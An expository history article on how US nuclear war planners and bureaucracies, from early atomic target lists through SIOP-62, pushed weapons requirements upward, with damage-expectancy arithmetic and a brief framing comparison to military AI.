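# How military planning bureaucracies raise weapons requirements: the nuclear record and military AI

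## What a military requirement is and how it can rise without a new threat

A military requirement is an official statement of what capability, and how much of it, a military force needs to do its assigned task. Armed services use requirements to justify what they ask to buy, from trucks and ammunition to nuclear warheads. A requirement can depend as much on how planners write it as on what the enemy does. In 1960 a staff in Omaha, Nebraska, drew up the first joint American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. Its damage rules called for three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004), an introduction to declassified documents. (A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.) One American bomb of about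 22 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki in 1945. Part of the difference was an allowance for weapons that would never arrive. The rest came from how the planners defined destruction, which did not depend on Soviet strength.

From 1945 to the late 1980s, American planners repeatedly concluded that they needed more nuclear weapons. The Soviet arsenal also grew for most of that time, so the American increase doesn't prove waste. Historians still argue about how much of it came from the planners' own methods and from rivalry between the armed services. The Pentagon is now writing rules and requirements for weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets or to act without an operator. These can be compared with the long and fairly well documented nuclear record, though how far the comparison holds is an open question.

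### From guidance to budget

A nuclear requirement comes near the end of a chain of decisions. The clearest unclassified description of the early links is GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from the General Accounting Office, the auditor that works for Congress. It sets out four steps:

1. The president issued a directive on what nuclear weapons were for and which broad kinds of target the plan should cover.
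2. The secretary of defense turned the directive into a policy document of about fifteen pages, with planning assumptions, attack options and objectives.
3. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, expanded that into an annex of some 250 pages, which contained the damage criteria.
4. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS) wrote the SIOP itself, a job of about 18 months.

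The JSTPS was based at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that ran the bombers and land-based missiles. SAC's commander also directed the JSTPS.

The quantities were set late in this chain. Presidential guidance was usually broad. Its four categories of target (nuclear forces, leadership, other military forces, and industry that supports a war) go back to the first war plans. The JSTPS decided which installations to attack and which weapon to use on each. Civilians in the office of the secretary of defense checked the finished plan against the guidance. They also discussed changes to the guidance with the JSTPS in advance, to learn how the planners would interpret them. This was a sensible way to avoid misunderstandings, but it also gave the planners an early say in their own instructions.

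The US nuclear war plan SIOP-62 shows how planners got from potential targets to a number of weapons. President Kennedy heard the figures in September 1961 in a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). Planners began with an intelligence inventory of more than 80,000 potential targets and cut it to a target list of 3,729 installations whose destruction they considered essential. Many of the installations stood close together, so 1,060 aimpoints (in nuclear planning, "desired ground zeros") covered all of them. Planners then scheduled enough weapons against each aimpoint to reach the assurance of delivery they wanted. The full force carried 3,267 weapons, about three per aimpoint. At that rate, adding an isolated installation to the list would raise the requirement by about three weapons, while adding one next to an existing aimpoint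 might not raise it at all.

GAO called the relationship between targeting and force requirements "indirect". The targeting staff planned how best to use weapons that existed or soon would, whereas the requirements process covered threats, technology and likely budgets five to ten or more years ahead. But GAO did find connections. The commands that would use the weapons began the requirements process, and SAC projected future targets from the current SIOP target base, adding threats it expected and removing those it expected to fade. If the damage planners calculated for the SIOP began to fall to levels they thought unacceptable, the requirement would probably rise.

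People closer to the first plan saw a tighter link. In *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, told the Navy's senior officers in December 1960 that the size of the target list would largely determine future force levels and would affect which types of weapon the country bought. This was a forecast, and Burke made it while quarreling with the Air Force over who should control the plan. GAO relied on briefings and interviews because the Pentagon withheld the policy documents and the details of the plan, so "indirect" is as much the Pentagon's description as the auditors' finding. In GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012), defense officials described the link the same way, although the command that had taken over SAC's planning role also made recommendations on the size of the stockpile.

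Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) is an example of a requirements document from before the SIOP. The command that would fly the missions wrote it, and its table of contents lists the targets and their justification, force structure, delivery accuracy, reserves, damage criteria and the use of multiple weapons. After such a study, a service asks for money, the secretary of defense and the president decide what to request from Congress, and Congress decides what to fund. Each of them can refuse, but few of the legislators who vote on the money can check the damage criteria in a top secret study, and those criteria do much to set the number of weapons required.

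### How a damage standard becomes a number of weapons

Damage expectancy is the probability that a target suffers the specified damage. GAO gives it as the product of two other probabilities:

DE = PA × PD

PA, the probability of arrival, combines the chances that a weapon survives until launch, works properly and gets through the enemy's defences. PD, the probability of damage, depends on the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, the target's size and hardness, and the distance between the target and the aimpoint. A memorandum to the secretary of state in the National Security Archive's *Oral Presentation of the Annual Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* describes a war study that assigned weapons totalling 100 megatons to Moscow and, allowing for PA, assumed that about 66 megatons would arrive.

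Suppose PA is 0.8 and PD is 0.9. One weapon gives a damage expectancy of 0.72 and leaves a 0.28 chance that the target escapes the specified damage. With two weapons the target escapes only if both fail, and the chance of that is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08. The general formula for n identical weapons is:

DE(n) = 1 − (1 − PA × PD)^n

The table gives the results for that target and for a harder one, with PA at 0.8 throughout.

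| Weapons on the aimpoint | DE when PD is 0.9 | DE when PD is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 6 | over 0.99 | 0.98 |

Raising the standard from 90 to 97 percent increases the number of weapons needed for the softer target from two to three. Across 200 such aimpoints, the change requires 200 more weapons and reduces the expected number of targets that escape from about 16 to about 4. Whether those 12 or so targets are worth 200 weapons depends on what they are. One can make a case for it if they are bomber bases that threaten American cities, but the case is much harder to make for steelworks.

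The rules for SIOP-62 contained standards of this kind. The draft policy that Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates enclosed in his *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* in August 1960 set a 90 percent probability of severe damage to nuclear delivery forces and to the main military and government control centres. For cities, it set a 90 percent probability of severe damage to half the industrial floor space. It also required at least 75 percent assurance that the necessary weapons would reach their release points. The planners exceeded that minimum, averaging 85 percent, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). For targets that directly threatened the United States, the figure was 95 percent because Soviet forces that survived could strike American territory, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets*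 (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog. A Navy staff memorandum, Blackburn (1960), in *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, put it as high as 97 percent for about 200 aimpoints. Burke objected that at such levels the planners were on "the flat part of the curve", where each further weapon adds little. He reported general agreement, except from the Air Force, that the assurance criteria were probably too high.

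The number of weapons required can also rise when PD falls, even if the standard stays the same. If analysts decide that a target is harder than they had thought and lower its PD from 0.9 to 0.6, meeting a 90 percent standard takes four weapons instead of two. GAO found that estimates of the hardness of some Soviet targets had changed several times, and that only one of those changes followed from Soviet action to harden them. The Defense Intelligence Agency made the others after nuclear effects tests, computer modelling or new intelligence. GAO did not say whether the estimates rose or fell, and the revised ones may well be more accurate. But the finding shows that an input to the requirement could change without any Soviet action.

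PD also depends on which effects of a nuclear explosion the planners count. They counted only blast, which explains much of the Nagasaki case. William Burr's *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004) collects objections from inside the government. Gates thought that counting only blast perhaps raised weapons requirements unrealistically. Burke pointed out that Hiroshima buildings that were left unusable and never repaired would not have met the damage criteria. Blackburn estimated that the SIOP approach would require 300 to 500 kilotons to match the damage done to Hiroshima by a bomb he put at 20 kilotons, though he was writing to win the Army over to the Navy's side. The JSTPS replied in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and so gave no basis for planning. This argument had merit, since a planner who relied on fire and got none would not achieve the required damage. Lynn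 Eden, a historian of nuclear planning whose work Burr draws on, considers mass fire predictable and estimates, very conservatively, that including it would double the damage. Physicists working for the Pentagon developed a method of predicting fire damage in the 1980s, but the JSTPS's deputy director cancelled the research in the early 1990s.

The arithmetic above assumes that weapons succeed or fail independently, but often they do not. If every missile of one type has the same faulty fuse, or if the hardness estimate is wrong, the second weapon tends to fail along with the first. In the extreme case, where the weapons all succeed or all fail together, ten of them give the same 0.72 as one. Planners dealt with this by cross-targeting, which meant sending weapons from different delivery systems and different bases against the same aimpoint. Burke noted that SIOP-62 backed up each missile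 with a weapon from an aircraft, and he thought this reasonable while data on missile reliability were so scarce. The formula can also err in the other direction, because it leaves out the combined effect of several explosions that each fall short of the standard. Under Gates's draft, planners were to take such cumulative damage into account.

By 1991, GAO reported, planners calculated a damage expectancy for every attack option, but no option had to meet a specified figure. Officers and officials judged whether the result was good enough. GAO added that planners tended to estimate conservatively because they wanted to be sure of achieving the objectives. Caution at each stage compounds. If the true PA and PD are both 0.9, one weapon has a damage expectancy of 0.81, but a planner who lowers each estimate to 0.8 gets 0.64 and concludes that reaching 90 percent takes three weapons instead of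 two.

George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* in November 1960 that the JSTPS was following its directives and that SIOP-62 should go into effect. He also found that so many steps rested on judgment that the computer calculations were of secondary importance. He worried about later plans, for the smaller force that might survive a Soviet surprise attack. If planners assigned those weapons inefficiently, they would calculate too little damage and then have "evidence" that the United States had too few weapons. The physicist David Hafemeister (1997), in *Reflections on the GAO report on the nuclear triad*, drew a related lesson from a GAO review of American bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. The review showed that officials had overstated the vulnerability of American forces and underestimated the performance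 of weapons already in service. Either error lowers the damage expectancy calculated for the existing force. Officials had also overestimated the performance of the proposed new systems, which makes buying them look like the remedy.

### Three tests for a ratchet

A ratchet is a process in which requirements rise easily and seldom fall, however the need for them changes. A brake is an institution, rule or decision that holds a requirement down or lowers it. Three tests help distinguish a ratchet from ordinary growth, and they apply to both drones and warheads.

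The first test is whether the requirement rises when the threat estimate has not. The revisions of Soviet hardness are a possible example. Such a rise can be justified, for example when political leaders give the force a new task. They did this around 1979 with the "countervailing strategy", which added flexible, controlled strikes at any level of conflict to the older task of assured destruction, the ability to destroy a set share of Soviet population and industry after absorbing a first strike. GAO's *Countervailing Strategy Demands Revision of Strategic Force Acquisition Plans* concluded that the new strategy would itself require improved capabilities. The test can also miss a ratchet if the threat estimate is wrong. GAO's *Triad Summary* found that the Soviet threats and air defences used to justify the B-2 bomber had been greatly overestimated. A requirement that rises with an inflated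 estimate looks justified until better information arrives, so the estimate needs checking against later evidence wherever there is any.

The second test is whether the requirement follows what can be built or bought. According to Strategic Air Command's history, the guidance for the plan after SIOP-62 let planners lower the prescribed damage level if forces fell short and seek higher damage against certain targets if forces permitted. Blackburn had already complained that SIOP-62, which was supposed to attack a minimum list of targets, had become an "open ended capabilities plan". This is weak evidence on its own, because a plan for fighting with the forces in hand ought to fit those forces, and the Joint Chiefs had asked for that in the later plan. The test is met when the stated need for future weapons grows to match what factories can produce or a budget can cover.

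The third test is whether the requirement stays up when the need falls. This has to be judged over several years, since weapons take years to build and a government may reasonably keep a reserve in case a threat returns. One counterexample is the American nuclear stockpile, which fell by almost three quarters, from 19,008 weapons in 1991 to 5,113 in September 2009. Yet GAO reported in 2012 that the four-step process for producing nuclear targeting guidance had remained virtually unchanged since 1991. The steps therefore cannot have been enough to push requirements up during the Cold War without the instructions and estimates that people fed into them.

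### Bureaucracy, rivalry or prudence

Three explanations could account for the growth in requirements. The first is bureaucratic interest, in which organisations ask for more weapons because these bring them money, missions and standing. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) quotes an interview in which Admiral Roy Johnson, the JSTPS's deputy director in the early 1960s, said that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". The second explanation is that American requirements rose in response to growing Soviet forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the growing Soviet atomic threat underlay all their efforts to coordinate the plans. The third is prudent planning under uncertainty, which can raise requirements even without self-interest or a growing enemy. Planners add a margin when they do not know how many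 weapons will arrive or how hard the targets are, and expect no second chance. The three can operate at once and predict some of the same things. A third weapon on an aimpoint could be a bid for a larger budget, an answer to better Soviet air defences, or insurance against the failure of a missile that had not been tested enough.

Most of the sharpest complaints about SIOP-62 came from Navy officers, including Johnson and Burke, who had a motive to criticize the plan because the Navy was competing with the Air Force for the nuclear mission. George Rathjens, who went to Omaha with Kistiakowsky in 1960, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986) that the Navy had instigated the visit because it feared the plan would strengthen the Air Force's position. The officers' figures may still be right, but they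 deserve the same scrutiny as SAC's.

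## 1945 to 1960: target lists and atomic stockpiles grow together

For the first few years after 1945, American target lists stayed short because the country had few atomic bombs. It had 9 in 1946 and 50 in 1948 (Department of Energy, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, 1993). Planners wanted to save them for the most critical targets but had very poor intelligence on what those were, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (1975), a study for the secretary of defense by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. Officials kept the number of bombs so secret that airmen had little idea how many they could count on. Meilinger's *Bomber* (2012), a history that the Air Force's research institute commissioned, describes SAC as weak at first. General Curtis LeMay took command in September 1948, and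 in a mock raid on Dayton, Ohio, most of his bombers missed by a mile or more.

Planners targeted cities because Soviet industry was concentrated there and a small stockpile could cover them. Edward Kaplan's *To Kill Nations* (2015), a history of American air-atomic strategy, traces the growth of the target list from about 20 cities to 104 in Offtackle, the war plan of 1949. Trojan, the plan in effect in early 1949, came between the two and assigned 133 bombs to about 70 cities. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's paper for the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), the expected results were the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity and 2.7 million deaths. The stockpile held 50 bombs in 1948 and 170 in 1949, so Trojan required most or all of the available bombs, and possibly more than existed.

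A panel under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon examined the plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Burr (2020) published its report for the first time in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*. The panel concluded that even a perfectly executed attack would not bring about a Soviet surrender or seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to seize parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It still favoured using the bomb early, as the only quick way to inflict serious damage. Burr suggests that the report may have added to the pressure for a hydrogen bomb, though it could be read as a reason to rely less on atomic weapons.

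### Airfields join the list

The Joint Chiefs soon added two kinds of target besides cities. In 1949, after the United States had joined the North Atlantic Treaty, they gave high priority to "retardation" targets, such as refineries and power plants whose loss would slow a Soviet advance. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, they gave top priority to the Soviet means of delivering atomic bombs. Planners called attacks on these "blunting" and attacks on industry "disruption". The three objectives were code-named BRAVO (blunting), DELTA (disruption) and ROMEO (retardation).

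Blunting targets were harder to limit than disruption targets. The Soviet Union had 134 major cities, but its bombers could move between airfields, so planners who wanted to destroy them all on the ground had to target every field they might use. Rosenberg reported in his Naval Historical Center paper that by 1955 planners had identified about 960 airfields as potential targets, which greatly raised their estimates of the weapons required.

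The clearest worked example comes from 1955, when the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon analysis staff, reviewed American war plans for the Joint Chiefs. Its *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12* credited the Soviet Union with about 284 atomic weapons, 1,530 medium bombers and 3,570 light bombers, or about 18 aircraft for every weapon. The American plans covered 645 airfields but left some 320 emergency fields untouched, at least 240 of which would be free of fallout. The analysts then considered a case they thought improbable, in which only 5 percent of the Soviet aircraft survived. The remaining medium bombers, about 77 of them, could carry 75 weapons to the United States. The remaining light bombers, about 178, could carry 85 percent of the other weapons against American overseas bases and allies. Even after losing 95 percent of its aircraft, the Soviet Union would thus be physically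 able to deliver almost nine-tenths of its stockpile once it had repaired a few bases.

The analysts concluded that the blunting mission needed more weapons, both for the first strike and for later attacks on surviving bombers and repaired airfields. The plans they studied already included attacks on 118 of the 134 major cities and would kill an estimated 60 million people. The analysts also wanted about 100 more weapons to use against troops in Central Europe, and about 130 more for Southern Europe and the Near East. But they weakened part of their own case by warning that if the Soviet bombers took off first, the American offensive might not materially reduce the damage those bombers did, however many airfields it destroyed.

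By then the hydrogen bomb had made weapons much more powerful. Between 1953 and 1956 the number of American weapons roughly tripled, from 1,169 to 3,692, while their total explosive force rose about 126-fold. The average weapon's yield rose from about 62 kilotons to about 2.5 megatons (2.5 million tons of TNT). Designers had also learned to make smaller bombs that used less fissile material, so factories could produce them faster. Bigger weapons might have reduced the number required if the target list had stayed the same, but the list grew too.

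| Year | Targets in a plan or study | Weapons in stockpile | Total megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | About 70 cities (Trojan) | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 104 urban centres (Offtackle) | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1955 | 118 cities and 645 airfields (plans under review) | 2,422 | 2,880 |
| 1956 | 3,400 aimpoints (SAC study for 1959) | 3,692 | 9,189 |
| 1960 | 1,060 aimpoints (SIOP-62) | 18,638 | 20,491 |

The target figures count different things, so they give only a rough idea of the trend. Between 1956 and 1960 the stockpile grew fivefold, yet the full force in SIOP-62 carried 3,267 weapons, fewer than one in five of those in existence. SAC's target list can't account for the rest, many of which were for battlefields and air defence. War plans set aside 80 weapons for NATO's commanders in 1952 and more than 3,500 in 1958. In 1956 and 1957 Army leaders considered a total requirement of 151,000 weapons,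 mostly for tactical use, reasoning that a typical field army might fire 423 in a day of intense combat. The United States never built anything like that number, so stating a large requirement did not guarantee that a service would get it.

### From intelligence to production

*The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg 1983) is the best-known account of how targets and weapons increased together. Better intelligence revealed more Soviet installations, and SAC added them to its lists and calculated how many weapons it needed to destroy them. The Joint Chiefs passed the military's requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the bombs, and production rose. With more weapons and bombers, SAC could plan attacks on installations it had previously left out, while intelligence officers kept finding new ones. Analysts who located real airfields and planners who assigned bombs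 to them could sustain this growth by doing their jobs, without exaggerating.

SAC's attack plans strengthened the effect. When SAC had few bombers, it planned to strike every kind of target in one large attack, to overwhelm Soviet air defences and bring more crews home. It still planned to attack everything at once after its force of bombers able to carry atomic weapons grew from 264 in the summer of 1950 to about 1,200 in 1955. The Joint Chiefs' ranking of target categories therefore made little practical difference. SAC also needed a weapon ready for every target from the beginning, because it would not be attacking in stages and so could not use the results of early strikes to decide which weapons it no longer needed to use.

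One episode suggests that longer target lists did not automatically lead to orders for more bombs. In early 1956 the Joint Chiefs told their commands to prepare studies of the weapons they would need in 1959, and some commands asked for more time. The director of the Joint Staff objected that a delay would hold up the production guidance due at the Atomic Energy Commission on 1 July. The Air Force chief of staff replied that the guidance didn't depend on the studies, and the Joint Chiefs agreed to extend the deadline, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. So in that year, at least, the military could tell the commission what to produce before it had worked out detailed target requirements. This doesn't rule out Rosenberg's mechanism over a longer period, since earlier studies and general expectations could have informed the guidance.

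Several people had the authority to question SAC's figures, but the National Security Council gave them little to enforce. The Joint Chiefs approved the annex that commands used to prepare their nuclear plans, but their requirements went to the Atomic Energy Commission through a military liaison committee. The secretary of defense's office took over the formal statement of requirements only in the 1960s. The Council's first policy on atomic warfare, NSC 30, reserved the decision to use the bomb for the president but let the military plan as it thought best. The policy came from an Air Force paper that argued against limiting military options, and civilian planners, including the diplomat George Kennan, endorsed it in 1948.

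Eisenhower had a chance to tighten this policy in October 1953. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a graduated policy under which the United States would first strike the forces attacking it or its allies, and reserve unrestricted atomic attack for retaliation in kind. Eisenhower preferred the existing wording, which treated nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. Rosenberg gives several reasons for this in his Naval Historical Center paper. Eisenhower wanted Soviet leaders to have no doubt about the American response, and he believed that the more terrible a nuclear war looked, the less likely they were to start one. He also knew that an explicit limit on weapons would help Democrats in Congress who accused him of weakness. Because he wanted the threat to be overwhelming, he would not necessarily have seen a plan that exceeded military need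 as a mistake.

### SAC's study for 1959

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) finished its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* in June 1956. Officials deleted the numbers of weapons before releasing it, but the remaining text explains how SAC arrived at them. SAC planned first to "win the Air Power Battle" by destroying the air power of the Soviet bloc, which included Eastern Europe and China, and then to systematically destroy the resources that supported the war. The study's target lists cover more than 1,100 airfields and more than 1,200 cities.

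SAC defined "air power" broadly, to include bombers, air defences and their bases, as well as government control centres, fuel stores, aircraft factories and nuclear research. The Joint Chiefs' scheme put many of these in other categories, and SAC acknowledged that its grouping was different. The definition mattered because SAC planned to use the most powerful weapons on air power targets. Moscow had 12 airbases, none among the 400 most important, but it also had 11 airframe plants or related facilities, 7 Air Force storage areas and 16 fuel stores. By counting these as air power targets, SAC made the city eligible for hydrogen bombs in the opening phase. The National Security Archive puts the yields for such targets at 1.7 to 9 megatons.

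According to the short section on justification, Strategic Air Command (SAC) included every target that matched one of its category codes and served either task. It justified each individual target by its priority number, adjusted for some operational considerations. A priority number ranks targets but doesn't show that a lower-ranked one is worth a weapon. SAC conceded that some low-priority targets had weapons assigned only because other commands wanted them hit.

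SAC required a 90 percent probability of collapsing all above-ground structures on airfields and in areas with air power targets. The probability for an individual target could be as low as 75 percent if its complex averaged 90, and the standard in Eastern Europe was 50 to 70 percent. SAC also wanted craters in runways, which required explosions at or near ground level. Its planners knew that these explosions would spread fallout over friendly forces and populations, but judged that losing the air battle would be worse. SAC also added allowances for crews that turned back, aircraft shot down, weapons that failed and bases lost to enemy attack. Because it expected no time for a second look, it planned to send enough weapons against important targets on the first strike for a probability of destruction "approaching certainty".

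The study's "reserve" was unusual because it consisted of weapons for targets SAC had not yet located, rather than spare weapons. Of SAC's 3,400 aimpoints, 2,345 were in its existing plans. The other 1,055, nearly a third, rested on projected intelligence. Some were real installations whose precise locations were unknown, and others were installations that analysts expected the Soviet Union to build. SAC requested weapons for all of them, though it assigned none to a particular place. There is a good argument for including them, because weapons for 1959 had to be ordered years ahead and the Soviet Union was clearly expanding its forces. SAC also stayed within its intelligence estimate of 5,975 targets in 4,500 areas. But a wrong forecast would count toward the requirement just as much as an airfield that had been photographed.

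SAC also allowed some targets to appear in the plans of more than one command. Representatives of the commands met to remove overlaps, but agreed to keep them for high-priority airfields in case one command failed to strike or did too little damage. They settled most of the others, but the American commander in Europe would not leave certain Eastern European ports and airfields near NATO's forces to anyone else. His reluctance is understandable, since aircraft from those airfields could have attacked his troops within minutes, but it meant that two commands could each count a weapon for the same target.

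SAC did the calculation twice. The first assumed no limit on weapons and covered all 3,400 aimpoints. The second assumed a limit of 69,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or its equivalent, apparently the amount SAC could expect to have. Within that limit, SAC could assure the destruction of only 1,209 aimpoints. Even that figure did not account for losses of bomber bases, because SAC assumed that the Joint Chiefs would make up any shortfall from their reserves. SAC also asked for a 60-megaton bomb, assigned to no target, as a deterrent and as insurance in case a surprise attack left it with few aircraft.

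The first version implies that the United States lacked weapons for almost two-thirds of its aimpoints in 1956. Four years later, SIOP-62 had only 1,060 aimpoints. The comparison is imperfect because SIOP-62's planners grouped neighbouring installations and used a different list, but it suggests that much of the apparent shortage in 1956 came from how SAC chose and divided its targets.

### The bomber and missile gaps

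Soviet strength was also hard to measure, and the largest errors overstated it. During a military parade in 1954, Soviet M-4 bombers flew over Red Square several times, and Washington began to fear a "bomber gap" in which the Soviet Union would have more long-range bombers than the United States. The M-4 could not reach the United States and return because it could not refuel in the air. From 1957 to 1960, after the bomber gap fears of 1956, Democrats in Congress warned of a "missile gap". New intelligence in the summer of 1961 indicated that Soviet intercontinental forces were much smaller than the US government had thought.

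Overestimates raised requirements in two ways. They increased the number of Soviet bases and missile sites that planners expected to have to attack, including those SAC listed on the basis of projected intelligence. They also made it politically harder for Eisenhower to limit weapons, and then helped to elect Kennedy, who had promised to close the missile gap. The stockpile kept growing after the estimates were corrected in 1961, from 22,229 weapons that year to 25,540 in 1962, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). One year's growth is weak evidence of a ratchet, though, because factories were still completing weapons ordered before the correction.

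The errors do not discredit all of the airfield targeting. In their 1955 briefing, Weapons Systems Evaluation Group analysts assumed that Soviet crews might fly one-way missions, which would make an M-4 dangerous even if it couldn't get home. The top two airfields on SAC's list were Bykhov and Orsha, in Belarus. Months before the study, a CIA bulletin reported that Western attachés had seen M-4s, or possibly shorter-range Tu-16s, at Bykhov and perhaps at Orsha. Both turned out to be Tu-16 bases. Those bombers threatened American allies and forces in Europe, so the airfields probably belonged on the list, even though the threat to the United States itself was smaller than it had seemed.

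### Attempts to hold requirements down

Eisenhower wanted to contain military spending, but his budget ceilings did little to reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. His "New Look" strategy relied on them to avoid another war like Korea and the higher cost of matching Soviet conventional forces. The Air Force had most of the aircraft to deliver them, and its budget authority rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, an increase of about a quarter after inflation, according to the Cato Institute (2013). Meilinger notes that by the end of the decade the Air Force received nearly half of the defence budget, Strategic Air Command (SAC) received a third of the Air Force's share, and SAC officers held nearly all the key posts in the service.

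LeMay took the spending ceilings as a reason to cut other forces. In a speech to fellow officers, he named 954 air power targets for immediate attack and proposed that the services not spend a "nickel" on anything else until they were sure they could destroy those targets. He saw no need for large surface forces because he did not expect a long war. The ceilings thus restrained the Army and Navy more than they restrained SAC, and gave both services a reason to attack SAC's figures.

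Technical review might also have limited weapons requirements. The evaluation group had the access and skill to test SAC's plans, but the Joint Chiefs told its analysts not to consider whether the attacks were feasible. The analysts had to assume that every allocated weapon reached its release point, which they called the most unrealistic assumption in their study. The instruction could have made the plans look better than they were. But a fuller review might well have increased the requirement, because planners usually respond to losses on the way to the target by sending more weapons. The group recommended some remedies that needed no bombs: more ground troops, better warning, more artillery ammunition and less exposed airbases. It also judged that if the Soviet army concentrated its whole offensive in Central Europe, no number of atomic weapons would be enough for a successful defence.

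In the summer of 1957, Army and Navy planners presented a joint critique showing that SAC assigned more weapons than necessary to the installations on its target list. TIME's *Defense* (1958) reported that the Pentagon was starting to use the word "overkill" for the power to destroy a target many times over. After presenting the critique, the planners proposed an "alternative undertaking", a list of the most important targets to strike if a Soviet attack had left only a quarter of the American force. It gave priority to government control centres and cities and included Soviet nuclear forces only where an attack would still be worthwhile. This shorter list was meant to supplement the main one and could have replaced it only if the government had decided to move money into conventional forces. Staff officers were still working on it in 1960.

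The Navy proposed a more radical idea, "finite deterrence". A submarine at sea was very hard to find, so a limited number of Polaris missiles could survive a surprise attack and then destroy enough Soviet cities to make that attack pointless. Such a force would not need to grow every time the Soviet Union built an airfield, and its commanders would not have to fire quickly for fear of losing their missiles. The Navy said commanders could hold the missiles back, use them selectively and cause fewer deaths than SAC's combined attack on cities and military targets.

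Air Force officers and their analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research contractor, objected strongly to aiming at cities because it meant planning to kill civilians while leaving the Soviet Union's remaining bombers and missiles free to strike again. RAND's analysts called retaliation against populations a "confession of weakness". They preferred to attack the unused Soviet forces and spare the cities at first, in the hope that Soviet commanders would do the same. This approach offered more protection if deterrence failed, but it brought back a target list that grew with the opponent's forces.

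The Navy also stood to gain from finite deterrence. An early Navy study of submarine missiles was among the first attempts to "stake out a claim" to a strategic role, as Burr puts it. The submarines' first targets were to be Moscow and other well-defended centres of population or industry, which suited missiles expected to land within about four miles of their aim. The Navy did not offer to give up its other nuclear forces. When Eisenhower's officials questioned the cost of aircraft carriers, Admiral Burke defended their nuclear mission and pointed out that the Second Fleet's carriers alone had 167 nuclear targets. The Navy's interest did not make finite deterrence wrong, and submarines were harder to destroy than bombers on a runway. But it made it easy for opponents to treat the proposal as a bid for the Air Force's budget.

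Eisenhower asked in 1958 what would constitute a minimum adequate deterrent. The National Security Council's staff gave the question to the Hickey Committee, which reported in February 1960. Official war aims adopted in the meantime called for the United States to prevail in a general war, so the committee asked which targets would allow that rather than which would best deter. It recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban targets, similar to SAC's but smaller. Gates gave the report to the new joint targeting staff, the JSTPS, as guidance for SIOP-62. The JSTPS was created partly because the arrival of Polaris had made coordination harder. The review probably held the target list down somewhat, but it confirmed the kind of plan the Navy had wanted to replace.

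### Kaplan's case for the Air Force

In *To Kill Nations*, Kaplan argues that the Air Force's plans were more reasonable than critics allow. He starts from the problem the Air Force had to solve, while historians who start from the size of the stockpile tend to find SAC's planning excessive. A Soviet bomber force could do enormous damage in a single raid, and American commanders might have only hours to find and destroy it, and later, against missiles, only minutes. In his account, the plans followed from these short warning times, poor intelligence and the aim of blunting a Soviet attack before it could do its full damage.

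The documents support much of this. In 1956, SAC's planners cited a "greatly compressed time factor" to explain their order of attack, the need for extra weapons and their refusal to wait for damage reports. The analysts who reviewed the 1955 plans had no bomber force of their own to promote, and they too asked for more weapons against airfields. By their figures, the Soviet Union had so many aircraft for each bomb that destroying most of the aircraft was not enough. Planners who remembered that crews had missed Dayton by a mile, even in peacetime, also had grounds for adding a margin.

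Blunting worked best, as the analysts had said, if American bombs fell before Soviet bombers took off, so the more a plan depended on it, the greater the pressure to strike first on uncertain warning. More weapons could not make up for arriving late, and past a certain point a faster alert or better-protected bases would have saved more American lives than another hundred bombs. SAC put a growing share of its bombers on 15-minute alert in the late 1950s, and the country built a chain of warning radars across the Arctic. Those measures addressed the problem Kaplan describes without adding to the target list.

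Short warning also explains why SAC targeted airfields much better than why it targeted cities. SAC planned the "systematic destruction" of industry for after it had won the air battle, when time would have been less pressing. The Moscow list included a penicillin factory, and every city on the lists had targets labelled simply "population". The evaluation group estimated that Soviet forces could fight for four to seven months on the supplies they already had, so the loss of factories would have mattered mainly in a long war, which LeMay did not expect. SAC could still argue that the threat of attacking cities deterred war. But the Navy was making the same argument for a submarine force that would have needed far fewer weapons.

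## 1960 to 1963: the first joint nuclear war plan

The Polaris submarine could do some of SAC's work, so the government had to decide who would command it and choose its targets. In 1959 the Navy argued for keeping control of Polaris. General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, proposed replacing SAC with a United States Strategic Command with Air Force and Navy components. The Joint Chiefs could not agree, and in May they sent separate views to the secretary of defense, according to notes in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*.

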